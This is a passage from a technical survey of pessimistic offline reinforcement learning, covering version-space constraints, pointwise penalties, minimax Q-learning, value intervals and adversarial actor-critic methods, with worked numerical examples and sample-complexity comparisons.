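Suppose that γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, and 2% of the comparator's discounted occupancy is on state-action pairs that never occur in the data. The concentrability coefficient is then infinite, which makes the simple bound vacuous. But ν can leave out those pairs and cover the other 98%. The off-support error is then at most 0.02 · D/(1 − 0.9), or 0.2 D, where D is the largest difference between the two functions' residuals on the missing pairs. If D is 10, the bound is 2, a fifth of the range of values. If F ties the values of the missing pairs closely to those of well-covered neighbours, so that D is at most 1, the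 bound falls to 0.2. The error is zero if the residuals agree on the missing pairs or if the data cover every pair the comparator visits.

Pairs that are rare in the data, rather than absent, can be included in ν or left out. Including them may require a large C₂, which multiplies the on-support error by √C₂, while leaving them out adds to the off-support error. With few data, it may be better to leave some of them out, but the factor 1/√n shrinks as n grows, so a larger C₂ becomes acceptable. The algorithm uses neither C₂ nor ν, so the split can be chosen in hindsight, in the analysis, and the bound holds for the best one. Several earlier methods instead required the user to set a cut-off on the density ratio in advance, which an offline learner has no reliable way to tune.

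The theorem also limits how much worse than current practice the learned policy can be. If the data come from the occupancy of a behaviour policy that belongs to Π, that policy has a coefficient of 1 and no off-support error. The learned policy can then be worse than the behaviour policy only by the statistical error and the misfits. This is arguably the most useful consequence for hospital data, although it assumes that a policy in Π describes what the clinicians did.

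The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a million functions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and no misfit, a dataset of a million tuples gives ε ≈ 43. That threshold would admit a constant shift of more than 650, although returns only range from 0 to 100. The formula is a better guide to how the threshold should scale, like V_max²/n, than to its value on a given dataset.

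### Penalties at every state and action

An older form of pessimism lowers the estimated value separately at each state and action, by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse one such method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), for problems that end after H steps. PEVI works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the reward plus the value of the next state by regression, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and chooses the action with the highest resulting value. The regression for the preceding step uses these lowered values in its targets.

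The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the regression error at every state, action and step simultaneously. The regret against the best policy is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along that policy's path, so this guarantee too depends only on the comparator. Jin and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the regret into parts. One part, which they call "spurious correlation", is the overestimation that greedy choices cause. The penalty makes this part zero or negative. The uncertainty along the best policy's path remains, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid it.

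In general it is hard to find a penalty that is valid at every single pair, because regression usually controls only the average error. Linear regression is the main exception. If φ(s, a) is a vector of d known features, the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where the matrix Λ sums the products φφᵀ over the data and adds the identity matrix. The penalty is large in feature directions that the data rarely contain.

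The penalty also requires a stronger assumption about the function class. Subtracting a penalty from a function in F usually gives a function outside F, so completeness does not guarantee that F contains the solution to the next regression. The usual remedy is to assume that the Bellman operator maps every function into F, including functions outside F. Jiang and Xie show that for linear classes this is the same as assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. The version space needs no such assumption because the constraint selects functions from F without altering them. In principle, it can also handle problems where the right features are unknown and the learner has only a list of candidate feature maps. The combined class is complete but not linear, so the penalty formula does not apply.

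Xie and colleagues compare the guarantees for PEVI and the version space when the linear classes are realizable and complete. Both contain the same coverage term, the comparator's average of √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. With d features and n samples, and leaving out the horizon and logarithms, this term is multiplied by √(d²/n) for PEVI and √(d/n) for the version space, so PEVI's guarantee needs d times as much data for the same accuracy.

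Xie and colleagues claim this gain only when the action set is finite and small. An earlier version of their proof used greedy policies and overlooked a factor that depends on the number of actions. The corrected version uses softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with a linear score. Jin and colleagues also note that splitting the sample can improve the factor d in β, because the values in the regression targets then come from different data than the regression itself. Some of the difference may therefore come from the analysis of PEVI rather than from pointwise penalties themselves.

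A bandit with many arms shows how the methods themselves differ. Suppose there are 100 arms with 100 records each, and rewards have normal noise with variance 1. ε must be about 0.0124 for the version space to contain the true means with 95% probability. A policy that always chooses one particular arm then scores 1.1 below that arm's sample mean. A policy that chooses uniformly at random among all arms scores only 0.11 below the average of the sample means, because f would have to lower all the arms at once and the threshold limits the sum of the squared reductions. Separate confidence bounds that together hold for all arms with 95% probability subtract about 0.33 from each arm's sample mean, and therefore from the score of either policy.

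Neither approach is always tighter. The joint constraint is tighter for policies whose occupancy is spread over many pairs, as it often is in long-horizon problems, because it does not assume that every estimate errs in the same direction. In this bandit it is looser for a policy that concentrates on a single pair, because the threshold has to allow for the noise in all 100 means, and all of the permitted error in f can then fall on that one pair.

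### Thresholds that are too small or too large

The bandit formula also shows how the threshold affects the choice. Suppose arm A has a mean of 1.0 and 30% of the data, arm B has a mean of 0.9 and 69% of the data, and arm C has a sample mean of 1.2 and 1% of the data. Rewards are nonnegative, so F contains only nonnegative functions.

| ε | Lower value of A | Lower value of B | Lower value of C | Choice |
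|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.10 | C |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none (tie) |

With the smallest threshold, the learner relies on the ten or so records of a rare arm almost as much as a greedy learner would. At a threshold of 0.1, it ranks B above A because B is more common, even though A is better and both have plenty of data. At a threshold of 1, the constraint allows every arm to be worthless, so the scores contain no information.

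A threshold ε that is too small can exclude Q^π, just as an overestimated residual can. The probability of this error must be small for all policies in Π simultaneously, because the algorithm searches Π for the highest score and will tend to find a policy whose low-valued functions the test has wrongly rejected. In the extreme case, a policy's version space is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention, so the algorithm would select that policy. Any implementation has to treat an empty version space as a sign that ε is too small or that F fits badly, not as a high score.

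A threshold that is too large only loosens the lower bounds. Xie and colleagues prove that every function that passes has a root-mean-square residual of at most √ε plus terms for noise and misfit. The bound on the regret therefore grows with the square root of ε, so a threshold four times too large roughly doubles it. A threshold that is too small can exclude Q^π, which can have much worse consequences. This is a reason to err on the large side, though it is hard to say how far without online tests.

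### Why the exact procedure is out of reach

The theorem assumes access to the policy with the highest score, but for most classes no known method finds it in reasonable time. Even a problem with 100 states and 25 actions has about 10^140 deterministic policies, each with its own version space, so checking them one by one is infeasible. Improving a policy gradually is also difficult, because a small change in π alters both the predicted return J_f(π) and the version space over which the minimum is taken.

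If F is linear, the score of a single policy is easy to compute. The predicted return is linear in the weights of f and the estimated residual is a convex quadratic function of them, so the minimization is convex and can be solved reliably. The search over policies is still hard. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies how to find a policy that is nearly as good as the best one in a given set, when the value functions of all policies in the set are linear in known features. It proves that this is NP-hard for a set of greedy policies. For sets that contain softmax policies, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features, under a standard complexity assumption. The paper does not assume completeness, so its results do not rule out an efficient algorithm for the max-min problem, but they show that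 linear value functions alone do not make it easy to search a prescribed policy class.

With neural networks, even one policy's score cannot be computed reliably. The constraint and the predicted return are not convex in the network's weights, so gradient descent may stop at a function that satisfies the constraint but does not attain the minimum. The resulting score is then too high, and nothing guarantees that it still lies below the true return. An unfinished helper regression, like a helper class that is too small, lets extra functions satisfy the constraint, which can lower the score but not raise it. A practical method would therefore need to take the most care with the search for the lowest value, even though nobody can check from the data whether that search has reached the minimum.

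For these reasons, Xie and colleagues propose a second algorithm, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the estimated residual and improves the policy in small steps instead of searching Π.

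## Constraining weighted averages of the residual

The constraint on the squared residual needs a helper function, and therefore completeness, only because of the square. Suppose we leave the square out. Let e_f = f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) be the one-step error of f on a tuple, choose a test function w of states and actions, and consider the average residual

E_μ[ w(s, a) · e_f ].

Because e_f is not squared, its noise averages out, and one next state per tuple is enough to estimate E_μ[w (f − T^π f)] without bias. This average is zero for every w when f = Q^π. One can therefore replace the version space with the set of functions whose weighted average residual is close to zero for every w in some class W, where the choice of W determines how much the constraint rules out.

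### The weight that gives the return

A single test function would be enough if we knew it. Let w be the density ratio d^π/μ, which says how much more often π visits a pair than the data do. Weighting by this ratio turns an average over μ into an average over d^π, and the telescoping identity then gives

E_μ[ (d^π/μ) · e_f ] = E_{d^π}[f − T^π f] = (1 − γ) (J_f(π) − J(π)).

If the average is zero, f predicts the return of π exactly. If its absolute value is at most ε, the prediction is off by at most ε/(1 − γ).

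In the three-state example, s leads to u or v with equal probability, and u pays 10 while v pays nothing. Suppose the process starts in s. With γ = 0.9, the occupancies of s, u and v are 0.1, 0.045 and 0.045. (The rest of the discounted time falls after the process has ended, where all residuals are zero.) Dividing by the data weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives density ratios of 0.125, 0.45 and 0.45. The flat guess, which assigns 5 to both u and v, has residuals of 0, −5 and 5, so its average residual is

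0.1 · 0.45 · (−5) + 0.1 · 0.45 · 5 = 0.

This function passes even though its squared residual is 5, because its errors at u and v cancel. It also predicts the correct return of 4.5. The function that is zero everywhere has an average residual of −0.45, which is 1 − γ times its error of −4.5 in the predicted return, so it fails a tight constraint.

The function that equals 4.5 in all three states also satisfies the constraint. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019) show in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* that when the density ratio is the only test function, a constant equal to the policy's return always satisfies the constraint. Such a function gives the correct return but assigns the same value to every action, so it can't guide policy improvement in algorithms that use f to decide which actions to make more likely.

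### Searching over a class of test functions

Since d^π is unknown, so is the density ratio, and Uehara and colleagues let an adversary choose w from a class W. Their method, minimax Q-function learning, solves

min over f in F of max over w in W of ( E_μ[ w · e_f ] )²,

with the average over the dataset in place of the expectation. If W contains the density ratio of π, the error of the predicted return is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest average residual that any w in W can produce. If F also contains Q^π, the best achievable value of that maximum is zero. F does not have to be complete.

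Because the average is linear in w, it is enough for some weighted mean of functions in W to equal the density ratio, even if the ratio itself is not in W. In a small problem, W could consist of suitably scaled indicator functions, one for each state-action pair. The constraint would then enforce the Bellman equation at each pair in the model estimated from the data.

For finite classes, the sampling error in the return is of order

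C_W V_max / (1 − γ) · √( log(|F||W|/δ) / n ),

where C_W is the largest value of any test function. C_W must be at least the concentrability coefficient C if the density ratio is in W. The bound for the squared residual contained √C instead, so for C = 100 this bound asks for a hundred times as many tuples. Part of the gap comes from the analysis, which uses the largest possible value of w · e_f rather than its variance. The variance is at most of order C V_max², since the mean square of the density ratio under μ never exceeds C.

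For some classes W, the maximum over w has a closed form, so there is no second network to train. If W is the unit ball of the function space defined by a kernel K, the squared maximum is an average over all pairs of records. Each pair contributes the product of its two one-step errors, multiplied by K, which measures how similar the two state-action pairs are. The kernel supplies the definition of similarity that Antos and colleagues lacked. Two different records have independent noise, so the product of their errors averages to zero for Q^π, and a badly chosen kernel weakens the test without biasing it against Q^π. Uehara and colleagues tried this on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, with a neural network for f and a kernel class for w, and it had the lowest error of the four methods they compared.

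A very large W brings back the original problem. Suppose W contains every function whose mean square under μ is at most 1. The worst test function is then proportional to the residual, and the squared maximum equals the squared residual. For the flat guess, the worst w is 0 at s, −√5 at u and √5 at v, so the average is √5 and its square is 5. With a finite dataset in which no state occurs twice, a function in W can also match all the noise, as an overly flexible helper does, and the maximum becomes the naive loss. Uehara and colleagues explain the double-sampling difficulty by noting that the squared residual corresponds to a class of test functions too rich for any dataset of practical size.

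### Intervals for the value of a policy

If W is too small to contain the density ratio, minimax Q-function learning can return a wrong value without any warning. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, compute an interval instead. With w scaled as above, their central quantity is

L(w, f) = J_f(π) − E_μ[ w · e_f ] / (1 − γ),

the predicted return of f minus a correction for its average residual. If w is the true density ratio, the correction is exact and L equals J(π) for every f. If f is Q^π, there is nothing to correct and L equals J(π) for every w.

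Suppose F contains Q^π. Then for any fixed w, the true return lies between the smallest and the largest value of L(w, f) over F. Searching over W for the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit gives

max over w of min over f of L(w, f) ≤ J(π) ≤ min over w of max over f of L(w, f).

In the three-state example, let F contain the true values, the flat guess and the zero function, and let W contain only the constant function w = 1, which treats the data as if π had produced it. The three values of L are 4.5, 4.5 and 10, so the interval from 4.5 to 10 contains the true return but is wide. If we add the true density ratio to W, all three functions give 4.5 under that weight, and the interval shrinks to a point.

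If W contains the density ratio but F may lack Q^π, one can instead take the extremes over w first and then search over f. Jiang and Huang show that, under certain conditions, both procedures give the same two numbers, but the upper limit in one is the lower limit in the other. The interval is valid only if one of the two classes is correct, and its length then measures how wrong the other class is. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, the class assumed to be correct is wrong.

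The lower limit can serve as a pessimistic score for choosing a policy. If F contains Q^π for every π in Π, no policy's score exceeds its true return. If W contains the density ratio of the comparator policy, the comparator's score equals its true return. The policy with the highest score is then at least as good as the comparator. Policies whose density ratios are missing from W only get lower scores. This includes every policy that visits state-action pairs absent from the data, because such a policy has no density ratio. These statements assume exact expectations, so they don't give a rate at which error shrinks with sample size. In their experiments, Jiang and Huang handle sampling error by bootstrapping, which recomputes the interval on resampled data.

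### Constraints scaled to the data

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out the statistics of this approach for finite datasets. For each policy they keep the functions f in F that satisfy

| Ê[ w · e_f ] | / √( Ê[w²] + λ ) ≤ √( ρ/n ) for every w in W,

where Ê is the average over the dataset. They score the policy by the lowest J_f(π) among these functions and choose the policy with the highest score. For finite classes, ρ is a constant times log(|W||Π||F|/δ), and λ is about ρ/n.

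The denominator adjusts each constraint to the amount of relevant data. If w is 1 at one state-action pair with N records and 0 elsewhere, the constraint without λ requires the mean one-step error at that pair to be at most √(ρ/N), the same form as the confidence bound in the bandit example. The term λ matters when N is not much larger than ρ, and it loosens the constraint enough that a handful of records cannot exclude any function.

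With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret against any comparator policy in Π is at most of order

√( K ρ/n ) / (1 − γ).

The coefficient K measures how large the comparator's average residual, E_{d^π}[f − T^π f], can be for functions that satisfy the constraint. If W contains the comparator's density ratio, suitably scaled, K is at most about the mean of d^π/μ over the state-action pairs that the comparator visits, which can be far smaller than the largest ratio. For example, if a policy spends 1% of its time on pairs where the ratio is 100 and the rest where it is about 1, then C is 100 but K is only about 2. This scaling removes the extra factor √C in the bound for minimax Q-function learning. It gives no advantage over using the squared residual, because Jiang and Xie describe a similar refinement of C for that case.

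For each policy, F must contain a function that predicts the right return and whose average residual weighted by w is zero for every w in W. Q^π meets both conditions, but simpler functions may too, such as the constant 4.5 in the three-state example. W can be any class. A poor choice of W makes K large, which weakens the guarantee, but the scores remain valid lower bounds.

When nobody knows what the density ratios look like, Zanette and Wainwright suggest using the differences between functions in F as test functions. For linear classes this amounts to least-squares temporal difference learning with an interval around its estimate. It requires no further modelling, but K can be very large. In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, the candidates have values θ and 2θ, and only θ = 0 is correct. Their differences are all multiples of (1, 2). With equal data weights, the average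 residual against this test function is

½ (5 − 6γ) θ,

which vanishes for every θ when γ = 5/6. All candidates pass, as they did when the helper came from F. Now take the density ratio for a process that starts in state 1, which is 2(1 − γ) in state 1 and 2γ in state 2. The average residual becomes (1 − γ)θ, so only the correct candidate has an average of zero. The class F is as incomplete as before, but the right test function makes completeness unnecessary.

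W can also include all the residuals f − T^π f. Every function that satisfies the constraints then has a root-mean-square residual of at most a constant times √(ρ/n), which is essentially the constraint of Xie and colleagues. If F is complete, the differences between its members already include these residuals. A learner can also combine several classes. The combined constraints are at least as strict as those of each class, so K is at most the smallest of the separate coefficients, but ρ is larger. Joining two finite classes of equal size adds only log 2 ≈ 0.7 to the logarithm in ρ. A learner can thus use guesses at the density ratio together with guesses at the residuals, and the guarantee holds if either set is adequate.

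For linear value functions with d features, Zanette and Wainwright also give a polynomial-time algorithm. It uses d test functions, one for each principal direction of the features in the data, so that finding the lowest value of a policy becomes a quadratic program with 2d constraints. The algorithm updates a softmax policy by adding a multiple of the pessimistic value function's weights to the policy's parameters. It works without completeness, but the coefficient in its bound is a maximum over all policies in the class, because the updates may pass through any of them.

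### Value functions as multipliers

All the methods above need F to represent the values of every policy in Π. One can avoid this by making the density ratio the main unknown. A distribution d over state-action pairs is the occupancy of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where d_0 is the distribution of initial states and P gives the transition probabilities. The time spent in s must equal the starts in s plus the discounted arrivals. The best policy is the one whose occupancy maximises the average reward E_d[r] under these linear constraints. Now write d as w · μ and attach a multiplier V(s) to the constraint for each state. The problem becomes

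max over w ≥ 0 of min over V of (1 − γ) E_{d_0}[V(s)] + E_μ[ w(s, a) (r + γ V(s′) − V(s)) ].

The second term is the negative of an average residual. At the solution, V is the value function of the best policy. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to w(s, a) μ(s, a), so w determines the policy without a search over a separate policy class.

Zhan and colleagues (2022) added a regularisation term to this method's objective. According to *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (Uehara, Kallus and colleagues, 2023), the regularised method needs only two functions to be realizable, the density ratio and the value function of the regularised problem, and the data have to cover only one near-optimal policy. The number of samples grows like 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted regret, so halving the regret takes 64 times as much data. Rashidinejad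 and colleagues (2022) use an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises violations of the occupancy constraints as well as using multiplier terms. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) put the weighted average residual into an actor-critic algorithm, which alternates between fitting a value function and improving the policy. According to Uehara and colleagues, the guarantees for these last two methods still depend on either a completeness-type condition or a value class that is realizable for every policy.

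Uehara and colleagues estimate the value function of a single policy. They penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour policy, with strength α, so that the best policy is a softmax of its own value function q. The penalty replaces the maximum over next actions in the Bellman equation with a smooth function Ω(q)(s′), which gives q = E[r + γ Ω(q)(s′) | s, a]. To find q, they minimise ½ E_μ[q²] among the functions that satisfy this equation on the data.

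Since Ω is convex but not linear, the equation describes a set that is not convex. Uehara and colleagues therefore relax it to the inequality

q(s, a) ≥ E[ r + γ Ω(q)(s′) | s, a ],

which does describe a convex set. The relaxation leaves the solution unchanged when the values are nonnegative, because minimising q² pushes q down until the inequality holds with equality. In the three-state example, where there is only one action, the inequalities require at least 10 at u, at least 0 at v, and at s at least 0.45 times the sum of those two values. The smallest values that satisfy them are the true ones. With a multiplier l(s, a) ≥ 0 for the inequality, the problem to solve on the data is

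min over q of max over l of E_μ[ ½ q² + l · (r + γ Ω(q)(s′) − q) ].

The multiplier acts as a test function, and one next state per tuple is again enough. The term ½ q² also makes the solution unique on the data, so the estimate approaches the correct value function there rather than just some function with the correct return. This excludes solutions like the constant 4.5.

The classes for q and l must each contain one particular function, and the data must cover the softmax-optimal policy. The root-mean-square error of q then shrinks like n^(−1/4). Competing with the best policy overall requires α to shrink as n grows, which raises the sample requirement to 1/ε⁸, worse than for the method of Zhan and colleagues. The sample requirement falls to 1/ε² when α = 0 and there is a fixed gap in value between the best action and every other one, but continuous state spaces generally have no such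 gap. Uehara and colleagues also cover the intermediate case in which near-ties are rare, with rates that depend on how rare they are.

The multiplier is less intuitive than a value function. In the three-state example it is 4.5 at s, 26.2 at u and 16.2 at v, even though the value of v is zero. It is large at v because the data contain many visits to s, half of which lead to v, but few visits to v. Like a density ratio, it depends on the dynamics, the policy and the data distribution.

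### Learning the test functions from data

In most applications, nobody can write down a plausible class of density ratios. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, build their test functions, which they call critics, from the transitions in the dataset. They train a neural network on half of the recorded trajectories to predict a vector of state features one and two steps ahead. A test function is any linear combination of the current features and the two predictions. They then freeze the network and fit the value function on the other half of the trajectories, so that the test functions cannot adapt to the noise in the records they are supposed to test. The maximum over linear combinations has a closed form.

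The method only evaluates a given policy. It also mixes the usual residual with a two-step residual, which compares V(s) with two rewards plus the discounted value two steps later. The two-step version can reduce the bias from restricting the value class, but it multiplies the probability ratios of two successive actions, which increases the variance.

Biswas and colleagues ran 100 repetitions in each of six environments: two small simulations, one of them only partly observed, and four robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. Their estimates, which used only the one-step residual, had a lower mean squared error than both fitted Q-evaluation and the kernel form of minimax Q-function learning in five of the six. In the faucet-opening task, the error was 0.14, compared with 1.96 for fitted Q-evaluation and 8.18 for minimax Q-function learning. The exception was the simplest simulation,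 where fitted Q-evaluation had an error of 0.018 and their method 0.144.

Since the methods also used different features for the value function, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the test functions. An ablation does. It shows by how much the error fell when the test functions included the predicted features rather than the current ones alone:

| Task | One-step residual | Equal mix | Two-step residual |
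|---|---|---|---|
| Door | −0.5% | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| Drawer | 24.3% | 1.2% | −19.2% |
| Button | 83.4% | 12.8% | −53.4% |
| Faucet | 85.2% | 33.2% | −36.0% |

With the one-step residual, the choice of test functions changed the error by a factor of about six in two tasks and hardly at all in another. Mixing the residuals mattered less. The best mix lowered the error from 0.144 to 0.119 in the faucet task and from 0.0836 to 0.0818 in the door task.

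These results somewhat overstate what an offline learner could achieve, because Biswas and colleagues set the tuning parameters for every method that had them in the main comparison by checking estimates from pilot runs against the true values. When they tried to choose the mix from the data alone, one of their two rules found the best setting in only 3 of 100 runs of the simplest simulation, and its mean error was more than five times that of the plain one-step residual.

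### Trading completeness for density ratios

Average-residual methods replace the assumption that the value class is complete, usually with the assumption that a second class contains a density ratio or a closely related function. The second class also lets them avoid the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which applies to learners given only a realizable value class.

| Method | What must be realizable | What the data must cover | Error with n tuples |
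|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | Q^π and density ratio of the evaluated policy | that policy | n^(−1/2) |
| Value intervals, used to choose a policy | Q^π for every policy, density ratio of the comparator | the comparator | exact expectations only |
| Residual orthogonalization with density ratios | a function with the right return and zero averages for every policy, density ratio of the comparator | the comparator | n^(−1/2) |
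| Regularised occupancy weights (Zhan and colleagues) | regularised density ratio and value function | one near-optimal policy | n^(−1/6) |
| Minimax soft Q-learning | soft value function and its multiplier | the softmax-optimal policy | n^(−1/8), or n^(−1/2) with α = 0 and a gap |

One benefit of the exchange is that enlarging a class can no longer violate the assumption, as it can with completeness. Larger classes still increase sampling error, as in ordinary regression.

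Whether a given W contains the density ratio is hard to find out. For a sepsis policy, the ratio says how many times more often the policy would bring patients into a certain condition and then give a certain dose than the clinicians did. No record contains this number, and medical knowledge about which treatments work says little about it. A partial check exists, because the true ratio satisfies

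E_μ[ w(s, a) (g(s, a) − γ g(s′, π)) ] = (1 − γ) E[ g(s_0, π) ]

for every function g. Uehara, Huang and Jiang use this equation to estimate w, with value functions as the tests. In the three-state example, let g be 1 at s and 0 elsewhere. The right side is 0.1. The constant weight w = 1 gives 0.8 on the left and fails, while the true ratio gives 0.8 · 0.125 = 0.1. If every w in W fails for some g by more than the sampling error, W does not contain the ratio. But a w that passes for all the functions g one has tried may still be wrong, so the data can refute the assumption and never confirm it. Completeness is arguably no easier to verify for a neural network, since it concerns T^π f for every f that the network can represent.

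The density ratio also does not exist if the policy visits even one state-action pair that is missing from the data, so no W can contain it. The squared residual can still exploit links in F between missing and covered pairs, but average residuals can do so only if W contains other suitable test functions, such as the residuals themselves.

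## Turning the constraint into a penalty that networks can be trained on

The second algorithm of Xie and colleagues penalises the squared residual instead of constraining it. For a policy π it solves

min over f in F of J_f(π) + λ Ê(f, π),

with one fixed weight λ for all policies. Gradient descent can work on such a sum directly, without having to keep f inside a region whose boundary depends on a helper regression.

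### One weight for every policy

The penalty looks like a Lagrangian, the usual way of moving a constraint into the objective. But an exact Lagrangian would solve

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over f in F of J_f(π) + λ (Ê(f, π) − ε),

which finds a separate λ for each policy, just large enough to bring the residual down to ε. With a fixed λ nothing holds the residual at ε, and it can be small for one policy and large for another.

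The bandit example shows how much this matters. For the policy that always chooses arm a, the penalty gives a lowest value of

R̂(a) − 1/(2λμ(a)),

where the constraint gave R̂(a) − √(ε/μ(a)). With ε = 0.01, the constraint deducts 0.10 from an arm with 99% of the data and 1.0 from an arm with 1%. To reproduce these deductions, the penalty needs λ ≈ 5 for the common arm and λ = 50 for the rare one. If λ is 5 for both, the rare arm loses 10 instead of 1. If λ is 50 for both, the common arm loses only 0.01. A fixed weight is therefore harsher on rare actions, relative to common ones, than a fixed threshold.

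If F is not convex, as is the case for neural networks, there may also be no λ for which the penalty gives the constrained solution. Suppose F has three functions that predict returns of 10, 6 and 0 and have residuals of 0, 0.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the policy's score is 6, the lowest predicted return among the functions that meet it. The penalised totals are 10, 6 + 0.5λ and λ. The second is the smallest only if λ is both below 8 and above 12, so no λ selects it.

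The penalty costs something in the guarantee as well. Let ε now be the noise allowance from the theorem for finite classes, which the estimated residual of Q^π stays below with high probability. Since Q^π is one of the candidates, the penalised minimum is at most J(π) + λε. The predicted return can then exceed the true one by up to λε, which calls for a small λ. On the other hand, the chosen function can have an estimated residual of up to ε + V_max/λ, because lowering the prediction saves at most V_max. This calls for a large λ. Xie and colleagues balance the two errors with

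λ = ( V_max / ((1 − γ)² ε²) )^(1/3).

Since ε shrinks like 1/n, the error then shrinks like n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for the constraint. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with the penalty, compared with four times with the constraint. The analysis may be too cautious for well-covered policies, because a low prediction for them requires a large residual, so the adversary can gain much less than V_max by predicting low.

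### Pessimistic soft policy iteration

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues is called pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI). It starts from the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability and repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. Find the function f_t that minimises J_f(π_t) + λ Ê(f, π_t).
2. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(η f_t(s, a)) and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

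If two actions each have probability 1/2, their values under f_t are 5 and 3, and the step size η is 0.5, the update changes their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The output is a mixture policy, which draws one of the T policies at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

To see why this works, imagine a problem with the same transitions but a different reward,

R_t(s, a) = f_t(s, a) − γ E[ f_t(s′, π_t) | s, a ].

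In this problem f_t is exactly the value function of π_t. The difference between R_t and the real expected reward is the Bellman residual f_t − T^{π_t} f_t. Writing J_t for returns under R_t, the regret against a comparator π splits into

J(π) − J(π_t) = [J(π) − J_t(π)] + [J_t(π) − J_t(π_t)] + [J_t(π_t) − J(π_t)].

The last bracket is the amount by which f_t overestimates the return of π_t, at most λε plus misfit. The first is minus the average residual of f_t over the comparator's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. It is small if f_t has a small residual on the data and the data cover the comparator. Only the middle bracket depends on how the policy changes. It equals

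E_{d^π}[ f_t(s, π) − f_t(s, π_t) ] / (1 − γ),

which is the advantage that the comparator's actions have over the current policy's actions according to f_t.

The exponential update, a form of mirror descent, keeps this advantage small on average. In every state,

Σ_t [ f_t(s, π) − f_t(s, π_t) ] ≤ 2 V_max √(2 T log|A|),

where |A| is the number of actions. The bound holds for any sequence of functions with values between 0 and V_max, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the current policy. The proof uses the fact that π_{t+1} maximises the sum of all past values plus an entropy bonus of weight 1/η. The bonus costs at most log|A|/η in total. Because π_t reflects the values only up to round t − 1, the policy also lags one round behind, which costs at most 2ηV_max² per round. With η = √(log|A| / (2V_max² T)) the two costs are equal, and they add up to the bound.

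Dividing by T and 1 − γ gives an average error that falls like 1/√T. With γ = 0.9, 25 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 10. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 1, a tenth of that range, then takes about 257,000 rounds.

This is where neural networks cause difficulty. Repeated multiplication gives

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ exp( η Σ_{i≤t} f_i(s, a) ),

so the policy depends on the sum of all past value functions. If these are linear in d features, their sum is linear too, and d numbers are enough to store it. A sum of networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the learner has to keep them all. For a network with 100,000 weights, 257,000 rounds would fill about 100 gigabytes, and choosing a single action would mean evaluating every stored network.

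Because the sum grows each round, the policy after T rounds could be any of up to |F|^T policies, and the noise allowance must cover them all. More rounds therefore raise the estimation error, though they reduce the optimisation error. Xie and colleagues find that the best compromise is T of order n^(2/5), or about 250 rounds for a million tuples if we ignore constants. The total error then shrinks like n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. For linear functions, the class of softmax policies does not grow with T, and the error shrinks like n^(−1/3).

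PSPI also requires stronger assumptions than the exact procedure. Completeness must hold for every policy the iteration might visit, not only for the comparator, because the argument uses the true residual of each f_t under T^{π_t}.

### Pessimism relative to the behaviour policy

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change what the adversary minimises. Let π_b be the behaviour policy, assume that μ is its occupancy, and define

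L(π, f) = E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ].

L(π, f) is the predicted advantage of π over the recorded actions under f. The adversary responds to π with the function f^π that minimises L(π, f) + β E(π, f), where E is the squared Bellman residual and β ≥ 0 is a fixed weight. The learner picks the policy with the largest L(π, f^π). This is a Stackelberg game because the learner commits to a policy before the adversary responds, and only the adversary's objective includes the penalty.

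For f = Q^π, L has a simple meaning. By the Bellman equation, Q^π(s, a) averages to r + γ Q^π(s′, π). Because μ is an occupancy, averaging γ Q^π(s′, π) over the data gives the average of Q^π(s, π) minus (1 − γ) J(π). The average reward under μ is (1 − γ) J(π_b). Putting these together,

L(π, Q^π) = (1 − γ) (J(π) − J(π_b)).

So L measures the true improvement over the behaviour policy when f is correct.

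The proof that the learned policy is no worse than π_b takes only a few lines. Assume that F contains Q^π for every π in Π and that Π contains π_b. Since Q^π has no residual and f^π is the adversary's best reply,

(1 − γ) (J(π) − J(π_b)) = L(π, Q^π) + β E(π, Q^π)

≥ L(π, f^π) + β E(π, f^π)

≥ L(π, f^π).

Each policy's score is therefore a lower bound on its improvement over the behaviour policy π_b. The score of π_b itself is zero for every f, because the recorded actions come from π_b. The learner can always score zero by copying π_b, so the policy it picks scores at least zero and cannot be worse than π_b.

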